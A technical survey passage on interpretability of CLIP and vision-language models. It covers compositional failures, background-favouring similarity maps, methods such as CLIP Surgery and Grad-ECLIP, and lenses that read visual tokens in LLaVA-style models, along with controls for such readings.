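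A model that knew each fact but couldn't combine them would choose correctly among the short statements and fail on the full caption. The researchers found this gap, but it explained only some of the errors, and the models also failed on single facts. Accuracy for each type of element fell mainly as the caption included more elements of that type, while adding elements of other types usually improved it.

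The replacement words described nothing annotated in the picture, so a perfect bag-of-words model could have passed this test. The test therefore exposes a different weakness from the tests with swaps. If a text vector were a sum of word vectors, replacing one word of four would lower its similarity to the original caption to 0.75, but replacing one of 12 would lower it only to 0.92. A long caption with one false detail can thus lie very close to the image because the rest of it is right.

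### Four controls for a closeness claim

Suppose a researcher reports that an image lies close to "a white cup on a blue plate". The claim becomes informative once the researcher also reports the similarities for these captions:

| Control | Caption | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped attributes | "a blue cup on a white plate" | clearly lower |
| Swapped relation | "a blue plate on a white cup" | clearly lower |
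| Negation | "a blue plate with no white cup on it" | clearly lower |
| Paraphrase | "a blue plate with a white cup on top" | about the same |

One control can't stand in for another. Kang and colleagues tested several models on three of these abilities, with the following accuracy in percent:

| Model | Swapped attributes (ARO) | Positions (What'sUp) | Negation (NegBench, MS-COCO images) |
|---|---|---|---|
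| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 61.3 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| NegCLIP | 72.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| SigLIP | 48.4 | 26.0 | 26.3 |

NegCLIP was better than CLIP at recognising swapped attributes, worse at negation and hardly better at positions. Koishigarina and colleagues found the same limit with their linear map. Training it on swapped words left accuracy on What'sUp at 31%, while training it on half of that benchmark raised accuracy on the other half to 54%.

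Paraphrases matter most for models trained on false captions, because these models may learn to reject any altered caption, including true ones. Gandhi and colleagues cite Kamath and colleagues, who found that the gains from such training were considerably overstated for this reason.

Comparing several paraphrases also shows how large a difference in similarity must be to be meaningful. If true descriptions of the cup have similarities between 0.27 and 0.31, a swapped caption at 0.29 is within the range that wording alone produces. The original caption, at 0.30, might still rank above the swapped one, but the researcher couldn't conclude that the model had matched the colours to the right objects.

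## Matching single patches to words in CLIP

To find out which part of a photograph CLIP matches to a phrase such as "a white cup", researchers compare the phrase with each patch separately and colour the image according to the results.

### How to build a similarity map

Normally, only the class token's vector goes through the image encoder's projection into the joint embedding. For a similarity map, a researcher sends the patch vectors through the same projection and calculates the cosine similarity of each result pᵢ with the text vector t:

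sᵢ = cos(pᵢ, t)

The researcher then arranges these values in the grid of patches, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and usually rescales the values so that they run from 0 to 1:

mᵢ = (sᵢ − min s) / (max s − min s)

Suppose four patches have similarities of 0.18, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. Rescaling turns these into 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Similarities of 0.180, 0.181, 0.182 and 0.184 would produce the same map, although they hardly differ. A rescaled map always has a brightest patch, even when the image doesn't show what the word names, as with "giraffe" and a picture of a kitchen.

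### Patch outputs that training never uses

CLIP compares the text only with the final state of the class token, so in the last layer the patches matter only through what the class token takes from them. That layer also computes new vectors for the patches, but CLIP doesn't use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that the matching score therefore has no gradient with respect to these vectors. The loss would be the same even if the final vector of a patch showing a cup were closer to "dog" than to "cup".

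The patch outputs aren't random, because the patches pass through the same matrices as the class token. But in the last layer, training fits the query matrix and the feed-forward network only to the class token. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) attributes the weak match between patches and text to this lack of direct training. The similarity maps have systematic errors, which are more surprising than noise alone would be.

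### Maps that favour the background

In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made similarity maps with five versions of CLIP on four datasets in which annotators had outlined the objects. For each map, they subtracted the average value outside the named object from the average value inside it. This difference, which can range from −100% to 100%, was between −9.9% and −27.9% for all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so on average the background scored as more similar to the object's name than the object itself did.

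Just reversing the map, so that dark areas become bright, improves it considerably. Li and colleagues compared a reversed map from earlier work with their own method, CLIP Surgery, which keeps CLIP's weights but changes how the last layers use them. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/16, in percent. Overlap is the average IoU with the object's outline.

| Map | Overlap, VOC 2012 | Contrast, VOC 2012 | Overlap, COCO | Contrast, COCO |
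|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 | −19.9 | 9.7 | −23.4 |
| Reversed | 37.4 | 18.5 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIP Surgery | 55.8 | 41.6 | 35.2 | 35.4 |

Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the attention between patches. A patch's query and the other patches' keys come from different matrices, so a patch on the cup may draw mostly on the table. Their replacement compares the patches' values with one another:

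original: softmax(QKᵀ) V

new: softmax(VVᵀ) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and the formulas leave out a scaling factor. In the new version, a patch usually resembles itself most, followed by patches with similar content, so a patch on the cup takes information mainly from other patches on the cup.

To support this diagnosis, the researchers measured how much attention the highest-scoring patch gives to the object. This is weak evidence, because if the map is reversed, that patch will often be in the background anyway. The effect of replacing the attention is stronger evidence. On the PASCAL Context dataset, using the new attention only in the last layer raised the contrast from −16.7% to 29.1%. Using it in several layers lowered the contrast to −7.7%, which the researchers attribute to instability caused by the altered outputs. They solved this by running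 the new attention on a separate path alongside the unchanged layers. Leaving the feed-forward networks out of that path brought the contrast to 34.3%.

The maps also had isolated bright spots in irrelevant places. Li and colleagues found much the same spots when they replaced the label with an empty string, so the spots, like patches that draw attention from every word, can't be evidence of a match with any word. CLIP Surgery removes the spots by subtracting what the maps for different labels have in common. Anyone reading such a map can also use the empty string as an easy control.

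All these scores come from tests using labels for objects that were in the picture. They show that CLIP Surgery can locate an object known to be present, but not whether its maps could reveal that an object is missing.

### Referred objects near the bottom of the ranking

The reversal also appears with phrases that single out one object. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, on RefCOCO. They selected the patches that lay mostly on the object a phrase refers to and ranked them among all 576 patches by similarity to the text vector. Most of these patches ranked near the bottom. They also ranked low in similarity to the class token, though not quite as low. Lee and Choi chart the distributions but don't give an average rank.

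They used this finding to speed up a LLaVA-based model that outlines objects. For a single phrase, half of the tokens they kept were the patches least similar to the text, and half were patches that contribute strongly to the class token. With two thirds of the visual tokens removed, the model kept about 90% of its performance. In a similar comparison for LLaVA-1.5-7B, *AnchorPrune* (2026) reports that prioritizing patches with low similarity worked better than prioritizing those with high similarity on every benchmark listed, although the gains ranged from 0.1 points to more than 11 on benchmarks with a similar scale. The paper doesn't claim that CLIP's similarities are reversed in general.

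Lee and Choi suggest that training pulls patches towards the text in proportion to the attention the class token gives them, which would pull the referred object's patches less than others. Their derivation is approximate, and the patch outputs of the last layer receive no such training signal. They also found that the token that supplies the text vector gives 68% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and only 14% to the words of the phrase. This is weak evidence that the text vector lacks meaning, since a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little.

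### What the patches pass to the class token

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, looked for the point in the last layer where the match between patch and word gets lost. On COCO, they compared the name of each object with several vectors for every patch. They recorded how often the most similar patch lay inside the object's box, and how much higher the average similarity was inside the box than outside. The results for CLIP ViT-L/14 were as follows:

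| Vector compared with the text | Best patch in the box (%) | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| Patch vector entering the last layer | 12.2 | −0.014 |
| Attention output for the patch | 55.5 | 0.111 |
| Patch vector after adding this output | 13.8 | −0.048 |
| Final patch vector | 14.0 | −0.048 |
| Patch's contribution to the class token | 68.9 | 0.287 |

Whether 14.0% is better than picking a patch at random depends on the size of the boxes, but the negative difference confirms that the final patch vectors favour the background.

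The last row uses the part of the class token's update that comes from patch i. Summed over the heads h, it is

cᵢ = (Σₕ αₕᵢ · xᵢWₕ) P

where αₕᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to the patch, xᵢWₕ is the patch's transformed value, and P is the projection into the joint embedding. Unlike the patch outputs, these contributions help to form the image vector, so the loss does shape them. It shapes only their combined effect, though. An encoder could still store information about the cup in a background patch and pass it to the class token from there.

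These results complicate Li and colleagues' diagnosis. The ordinary attention output already favours the object, and the advantage disappears only when the layer adds this output to the patch's existing vector. The last feed-forward network can't be the main cause, because the result is nearly the same before and after it. Perhaps the new attention in CLIP Surgery helps by producing an update that outweighs the old vector.

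### Useful patterns in the word-by-patch table

A similarity map compares every patch with one vector for the whole text. *Is CLIP ideal?*, by Kang and colleagues, instead compares every patch with every word token, which gives a table with one row per word and one column per patch. The words for an object had low cosine similarities with the patches that showed it. They then trained a small network to predict from this table alone whether a caption fits an image, and it still did better than CLIP on most of their tests.

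Both findings can hold because a consistently low value is as informative as a consistently high one. Suppose a picture shows a backpack on the left and a glove on the right, and the table contains these similarities:

| Word | Backpack patch | Wall patch | Floor patch | Glove patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "backpack" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| "glove" | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The lowest value in each row marks the right object, while the brightest patch for both words is the wall. Anyone reading the rows as maps would therefore conclude that CLIP had found neither object. A network trained to use the low values can still locate the backpack to the left of the glove.

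The network has two convolutional layers and trained on about 20,000 examples, with both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and training images from COCO, accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Network on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions (What'sUp) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| Attributes of computer-generated objects (CLEVR) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Attributes in photographs (ARO) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
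| Negation (NegBench, COCO images) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

The researchers' argument that a single vector can't represent binding doesn't apply to the table, which keeps a separate vector for each word and patch. But not all of the gain comes from CLIP's vectors. For words such as "left of", Kang and colleagues replaced the row of similarities with a fixed random pattern, so the network recognises the relation from a label they supplied. A version trained on computer-generated images scored 59.8% on SugarCrepe's captions with swapped objects, slightly below CLIP's 60.2%. Another version, which used a language model to find new relation words, reached only 63.8%.

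Any fixed rule for reading the table has to assume either that high values indicate a match or that low values do. For the basic score in *ABE-CLIP*, Zhang and colleagues average each word's similarities to its K most similar patches, then average over all words. In the example above, with K = 1, both words would get their score from the wall. Zhang and colleagues refine the vectors before using this kind of score and show that this sharpens the match between words and patches.

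### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP also looks at what each patch passes to the class token, but weights it by its effect on one particular match. Zhao and colleagues first calculate the similarity S between the image and the text. They then determine the gradient of S for each dimension c of the class token's attention output o. The map's value for patch i is

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ Σ_c (∂S/∂o_c) · v_ic)

where v_ic is dimension c of the patch's value vector, and λᵢ measures how well the patch's key matches the class token's query. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2. A patch with the value vector (2, 1) and a λ of 1 gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A patch with the vector (1, 4) and a λ of 0.5 gets 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.15, which the method sets to 0.

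Zhao and colleagues object that CLIP Surgery alters the model and that a similarity map can highlight a patch whose output has no effect on the image vector. Their own method also departs from CLIP's computation, though less so. It treats the layer's heads as a single head. It also uses the scores from before the softmax, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because the softmax weights single out very few patches.

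One comparison of several maps for CLIP ViT-B/16 includes MaskCLIP, a similarity map that uses the last layer's value vectors instead of the patch outputs.

| Map | Brightest point on the object (%) | Overlap with the outline (IoU) | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 12.2 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| MaskCLIP | 40.4 | 0.248 | 0.285 | 0.334 |
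| CLIP Surgery | 57.6 | 0.347 | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 89.0 | 0.287 | 0.246 | 0.384 |

The first two columns use outlined objects in ImageNet pictures. CLIP Surgery's map covers more of the object, while the brightest point in Grad-ECLIP's map falls on it much more often. ImageNet pictures tend to have one main object, so a map that ignored the text and marked that object would also do well. For pictures with several things to find, Zhao and colleagues offer examples, such as a map for "holding" that highlights a person's hands.

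The deletion score averages CLIP's classification accuracy over 100 steps, each of which removes the next-brightest 0.5% of pixels. Deletion tests can fail when a model can answer from the question alone, but here CLIP needs the image to choose among 1,000 classes. Grad-ECLIP's lower score is therefore good evidence that it marks pixels that matter for the match. In the insertion test, which adds the brightest pixels first, Grad-ECLIP was no better than CLIP Surgery.

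Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to predict which of two captions CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Participants always did the task without maps first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

A Grad-ECLIP map doesn't show whether the whole phrase matches the picture. Given the phrase "white horse" and a picture without one, Grad-ECLIP highlighted a horse that wasn't white. A researcher who saw only the map could conclude that CLIP had found a white horse.

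Nam and colleagues look for such errors on the text side. They apply gradient-weighted attention to the words in CLIP's text encoder, but keep the negative values. They count a word as a mismatch if its total is negative enough. When one noun in a COCO caption was wrong, the method identified it in 73.2% of cases with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 83.6% with a larger model. On captions written by vision-language models, it found a wrong word in only 19.3% and 34.8% of cases.

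### Encoders with patch-level training

If the reversal occurs because training ignores the patch outputs, a loss that includes them should help. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this by adding a second task to CLIP's contrastive training. A student network receives an image with 75% of its patches masked, while a teacher network receives the whole image. In iBOT, an older method, the student must reproduce the teacher's output only for the masked patches. The new method, iBOT++, requires this for the visible patches too.

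The researchers trained three versions of CLIP on the same data and labeled each part of an image with the class name whose vector was most similar. On PASCAL Context, the average overlap with the true outlines was 4.3% for plain CLIP, 8.0% with iBOT and 22.9% with iBOT++. The added loss uses no text, so patches can match words much better without training on patch-word pairs. Cao and colleagues suggest that iBOT lets the visible patches' vectors take almost any form that helps reconstruct the masked ones.

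Their finished model also does better than other recent encoders. On VOC, it scored 44.4%, against 26.8% for a SigLIP 2 model of similar size. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, it led DINOv3 by only 0.4 points, 25.1% to 24.7%. These scores aren't comparable with those of CLIP Surgery, because in these tests the model also has to choose the right class for each part of the image.

A model that does better on whole images doesn't always produce better maps. In the previous generation of the same model family, a large model scored 2.6% on ADE20K, while a smaller model trained to imitate it scored 20.8%. The large model was better at the other tasks.

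Other encoders do use text to train their representations of parts of the image. *β-CLIP* (2025) makes the contrastive comparison depend on the phrase. In its example images, both ordinary CLIP and a CLIP model fine-tuned on long captions highlighted a bird's beak even for "wings" and "body". One version of β-CLIP largely suppressed the background, while another initially had more background noise. Example images can't show how often the maps are right. Training on regions may also have a drawback. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, 2026) cites evidence that projecting patches into the text space can destroy the pattern of similarities among them, even when accuracy on whole images stays the same.

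The TIPSv2 results are good evidence that training on all patches makes their content easier to match with words. But Cao and colleagues used the last layer's value vectors in these tests, as MaskCLIP does, so their scores don't show whether a map made from the final patch outputs would be reliable. Before treating bright patches as matches in a new encoder, a researcher should use images with outlined objects to check that the chosen vectors give a positive contrast.

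## Finding the words nearest to a patch inside a language model

CLIP's patch vectors match words poorly, but LLaVA uses a learned connector (a single matrix or a small network) to turn them into visual tokens, which pass through the same layers as words. A researcher can therefore take a patch's vector from the residual stream at any layer and find the words nearest to it.

If a patch shows a cup and the word nearest to it is "cup", the model seems to have connected the two. But several early papers reported that visual tokens were rarely near a meaningful word when they entered the language model. Either the tokens didn't resemble words, or the researchers had compared them with the wrong vectors.

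### Three ways to look up a word

The embedding lens compares the patch's vector h with the input embedding e of every word w in the vocabulary, which is the vector with which that word enters the first layer:

score(w) = cos(h, e_w)

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, uses the output vocabulary matrix U instead. A language model normally applies this matrix only after the last layer, to score every possible next word. The logit lens applies it to any token at any layer:

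probabilities = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model performs before its final step. Each word's score is a dot product, so a word with a long output vector can outscore a word whose vector is closer in direction to h. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the output vectors are (1, 0.5) for "cup" and (2, 0) for "the". The vector for "cup" points in the same direction as h, but "cup" scores 2.5 and "the" scores 4.

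Fan and colleagues prefer the embedding lens because they think the logit lens can't show whether a meaning came with the visual token or the language model added it. That also depends on the layer, since the language model has added nothing before its first layer. A clearer drawback of the logit lens is that it gives a prediction of the next word. In *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), for example, the logit lens returned "potato" for a patch showing the written word "couch".

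Their own method, also called LatentLens, compares patches with words in context. They ran phrases such as "stone tower with gold clocks" through the language model and stored the vector of each token at several layers. If r is the stored vector of token t in phrase j at layer m, then

score(j, t, m) = cos(h, r_jtm)

The lens returns the highest-scoring tokens and their phrases. The comparison set comes from about three million descriptions of image regions in the Visual Genome dataset. The set holds vectors from eight layers, with at most 20 for each vocabulary token at each layer.

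Context matters because a language model soon transforms its input embeddings. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, a text token's similarity to its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while a visual token's often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. Even when they first entered the language model, visual tokens tended to be closest to text vectors from later layers, such as layer 8 or 16. The embedding lens therefore compares visual tokens with words that the model has not yet processed, and the logit lens compares them with vectors meant for the model's output.

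### Early readings of LLaVA and the removal of object tokens

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Clement Neo and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5. Citing earlier work, they assumed that visual tokens don't correspond to vocabulary words when they leave the connector. But in later layers, the logit lens produced fitting words for many patches. In the best layer for each image, usually around the 26th of 33, the top word was the object's class name for an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5%.

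Choosing the best layer for each image raises these figures, but requiring the exact class name lowers them. For example, some patches on a patterned sweater yielded "diam", probably the start of "diamond", which counts as a miss.

The researchers also tested where LLaVA stores information about an object. Before the visual tokens reached the language model, they replaced some of them with an average token calculated from 50,000 other images. They then asked the model to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" For the first two tests, they used images with a small object that the model recognised normally but not when noise covered it, which ruled out cases where the model could guess the object from its surroundings.

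The table shows how many of the originally correct answers became wrong, in percent. The token numbers are averages for the first two tests.

| Tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| With the highest gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
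| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The information is mostly near the object but not confined to it, since the neighbouring tokens more than double the effect. Tokens with unusually long vectors, which include the sinks that LLaVA inherits from its image encoder, hardly matter here. The first two tests seem to have used only about 40 of the 4,318 images that passed the filters, since all their percentages are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41. Even so, the difference from random tokens is far too large to be chance.

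*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats this kind of test on three models, including newer ones from the InternVL family. Removing the object's tokens again impaired recognition, and it impaired localization even more.

Neo and colleagues also left the tokens in place and blocked the last text token from attending to the object and its surroundings. Even when they blocked this attention in all layers, LLaVA kept 67% of its performance on the open questions, compared with about 13% when they removed the tokens. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer through other tokens, perhaps those just before the last one.

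### LatentLens on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues combined three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector in each of the nine resulting models, using detailed captions. For each model, they took 100 patches from 100 images and applied all three lenses at nine layers, from the input to the end. They also tested six existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

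GPT-5 judged the results from the five nearest words and the image, which had a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. It could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what is in the box) or global (present elsewhere in the image). A visual token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of the five words.

The judge matched the researchers' own labels in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

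LatentLens made an average of 68% of visual tokens interpretable across all 15 models and the layers tested, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. In almost all nine trained models, its share stayed between 60% and 85% across the layers. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers and did well only in the late layers of some models, reaching 60% to 80% with OLMo.

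The embedding lens made 34% to 62% of tokens interpretable when the language model was OLMo, 20% to 50% with LLaMA3 and less than 20% with Qwen2. Similarities were low even for words that fit the patch, roughly 0.07 to 0.15 in early trials with OLMo and CLIP. Low similarities can still produce a useful ranking, as with the modality gap in CLIP.

Krojer and colleagues also tried Tuned Lens, which trains a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. It was no substitute for a different comparison set, as these averages across layers show (in percent):

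| Model | Logit lens | Tuned Lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3 with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

### Was it the model or the tool?

Every lens was tested on the same models with the same judge, so the models alone can't explain the low shares under the older lenses. With OLMo, even the embedding lens gives fitting words for many visual tokens as they enter the language model. Researchers could have discovered this years earlier if they had tried more models. Krojer and colleagues say they too had taken the old assumption for granted and should have tested it on the first day.

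Some of the difference may come from which words each lens can return, instead of from their context. LatentLens can only return words that people use to describe pictures, while a full vocabulary also contains fragments of computer code such as "CascadeType", which the logit lens returned for one patch. Limiting the older lenses to the 26,862 tokens in the LatentLens set would show how much of the difference comes from the word set.

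Even with a suitable word list, the score can be low early in training. In the model that combines OLMo and CLIP, only 12% of tokens were interpretable with LatentLens after 100 of 12,000 training steps, compared with 71% by the end of training.

Two large models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached only 33% to 35% with LatentLens. For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, this too seems to be largely a fault of the tool. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, first looked for the attention heads that let a model read out text in images. They then added up the matrices W that determine what these heads copy, and applied the logit lens to the result:

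L = Σₕ Wₕ

probabilities = softmax(U · norm(L h))

This method imitates what the heads would output if they all attended only to the patch. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it yielded "cloud" for a patch of clouds, and its readings made sense from layer 0. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B, its interpretability score, averaged over layers, was 40.5 points higher than LatentLens's. In the other models, the two methods were about equally good.

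The earlier reports are therefore better evidence about the lenses than about the visual tokens. Even if a method finds a fitting word for a token, the model may not use the token that way. The lens from Feucht and colleagues comes closer to showing that the model does, because it is built from heads that the model needs for reading text.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

If a model calls a red traffic light green, the visual tokens may lack the colour, or the model may not use the colour they contain. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Each question listed the possible answers, such as 11 colours or five shapes.

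Their probe, VELens, starts from the logit lens but uses ranks instead of probabilities. For each patch on the object, it calculates the share of competing words that rank below the right one:

s = (competing words ranked below the right word) / (all competing words)

For a yellow car, the competing words are the other ten colours. If "yellow" ranks only 900th in the whole vocabulary but above eight of those ten, s is 0.8. The full method also includes word variants with capitals or spaces. The probe averages s over the patches in the object's box to get one number per layer. A small classifier, trained on attributes that annotators marked as present or absent, then uses these numbers to determine whether there is evidence of the attribute.

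The object probe compares the object's name with the rest of the vocabulary and learns to tell patches inside the box from patches outside it. A version based on attention from the object's name did better in LLaVA, with an AUROC of 1.00 rather than 0.90. Veikherman and colleagues count the evidence as present only if the probes detect both the object and the right attribute. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

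In one example, the logit lens yields nothing meaningful in LLaVA's early layers for patches sampled from a plate in a photograph. "Plate", "white" and "round" appear only from the middle layers onwards. For a hat and a bowl in other pictures, the object's name ranks first from the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appear later.

LLaVA receives nothing from the image after the input, so the information about the plate must already be in the visual tokens before the middle layers, although perhaps in other patches or in a form that the language model has to process first. LatentLens often finds fitting words in early layers where the logit lens finds none, so the late appearance of "plate" may only mean that the token has come closer to the output vectors.

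### Bounds on missing information

The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since probes can miss evidence or report evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds. They made one version of each image with noise over the object and another with everything else blurred. Let d be the share of errors in which the probes find the evidence in the original image, d₋ the share with noise and d₊ the share with blur. The true share μ of errors with unused information then satisfies

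1 − (1 − d)/(1 − d₋) ≤ μ ≤ d/d₊

The lower bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, so information would be missing in at most 22.5% and 39.0% of errors. The LLaVA bound implies that the probes still found the evidence in about 31% of the noisy images, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 is about 0.775. The upper bound is not very informative because blurring the surroundings hardly changed the detection rate.

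The lower bound assumes that when the model lacks the information, the probes indicate its absence at least as often as they do for noisy images. If the model has recognised a traffic cone but not its colour, "orange" may still outrank the other colours because it often occurs with "traffic cone" in text, and the probes would wrongly indicate evidence of the colour. Noise can hide the cone itself and remove this false clue. The probes would then make this error less often on noisy images than on the original ones, and the lower bound would be too high.

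The labels are another problem. To shorten the lists of answers, the researchers merged "off white" into "gray" and "octagonal" into "triangular". A model that calls an off-white wall white is therefore marked wrong. A probe trained on the same labels may learn to find "gray" there, and the case would then count as information the model didn't use.

The researchers also tried to correct the errors by adding 2 to the attention scores from text tokens to the object's patches before the softmax, which multiplies the patches' weight relative to other tokens by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, but made just under 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

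The difference supports the diagnosis and fits the earlier finding that models can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. But three quarters of the supposedly unused information stayed unused, so too little attention to the object can't be the whole explanation. The study is good evidence that these models often have the information they need when they get a colour or material wrong, though the true figure could be lower than 77.5%.

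### Controls for nearest-word readings

Every patch has a nearest word, even if it resembles no word. Results therefore need to be compared with a baseline from a case in which the lens should find nothing, such as the 12% that LatentLens reached with a barely trained connector. For a particular word, images without the object can provide the baseline. Feucht and colleagues compared the highest probability of a word such as "backpack" in images with and without a backpack. Their lens separated the two groups almost perfectly across layers, while the plain logit lens worked mainly in late layers.

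Their lens was much worse at showing where the object was. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the patches it marked had an average IoU of 0.190 with the object's outline, compared with 0.161 for the plain logit lens and 0.167 for a lens made from random heads. A fitting word may therefore be evidence that the object is somewhere in the picture, but not that this patch depicts it.

Frequent words can rank above informative ones. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens returned commas, "a" and "in" for patches in late layers. After the researchers removed a component shared by text vectors, the same patches returned "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are only examples, but removing this shared component is a sensible control. Ranking a word only against plausible alternatives, as VELens does with colours, also works, because "white" is then not compared with "the".

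A judge may be too lenient, especially when only one of five words has to match. A judge that accepted one unrelated word in 40 would find about 12% of tokens interpretable, since 1 − 0.975⁵ is 0.12. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the judge accepted about 38% of tokens, mostly because of the same few general words, such as "background" and "outside". To measure this leniency, researchers can give the judge words that belong to a patch from a different image.

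In a breakdown covering ten of the models, the judge classed 65% of the accepted words as concrete, 19% as abstract and 16% as global. Only the concrete words support a claim about grounding, so the share of patches with such evidence is below 68%. Krojer and colleagues also retrained a connector with a different random seed and found that only about half of the five nearest tokens stayed the same, although the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed.

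The words a lens finds may not affect the model's answer. The models with DINOv2 had about as many interpretable tokens as the others but wrote clearly worse captions. Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether the words they found influence what a model writes. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

The control is to replace the visual token and see whether the model's output changes. In a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words in background patches, as if the model had stored the count there. When they replaced those tokens, the description stayed the same and the logit lens still showed the numbers, so the language model had apparently produced the numbers itself.

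Feucht and colleagues obtained the opposite result by editing visual tokens. They subtracted one concept and added another, using the directions that their reading heads respond to. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". These directions can therefore affect what the model writes about objects as well as text. An edit of the same size in a random direction would show how much of such a change comes simply from disturbing the tokens.
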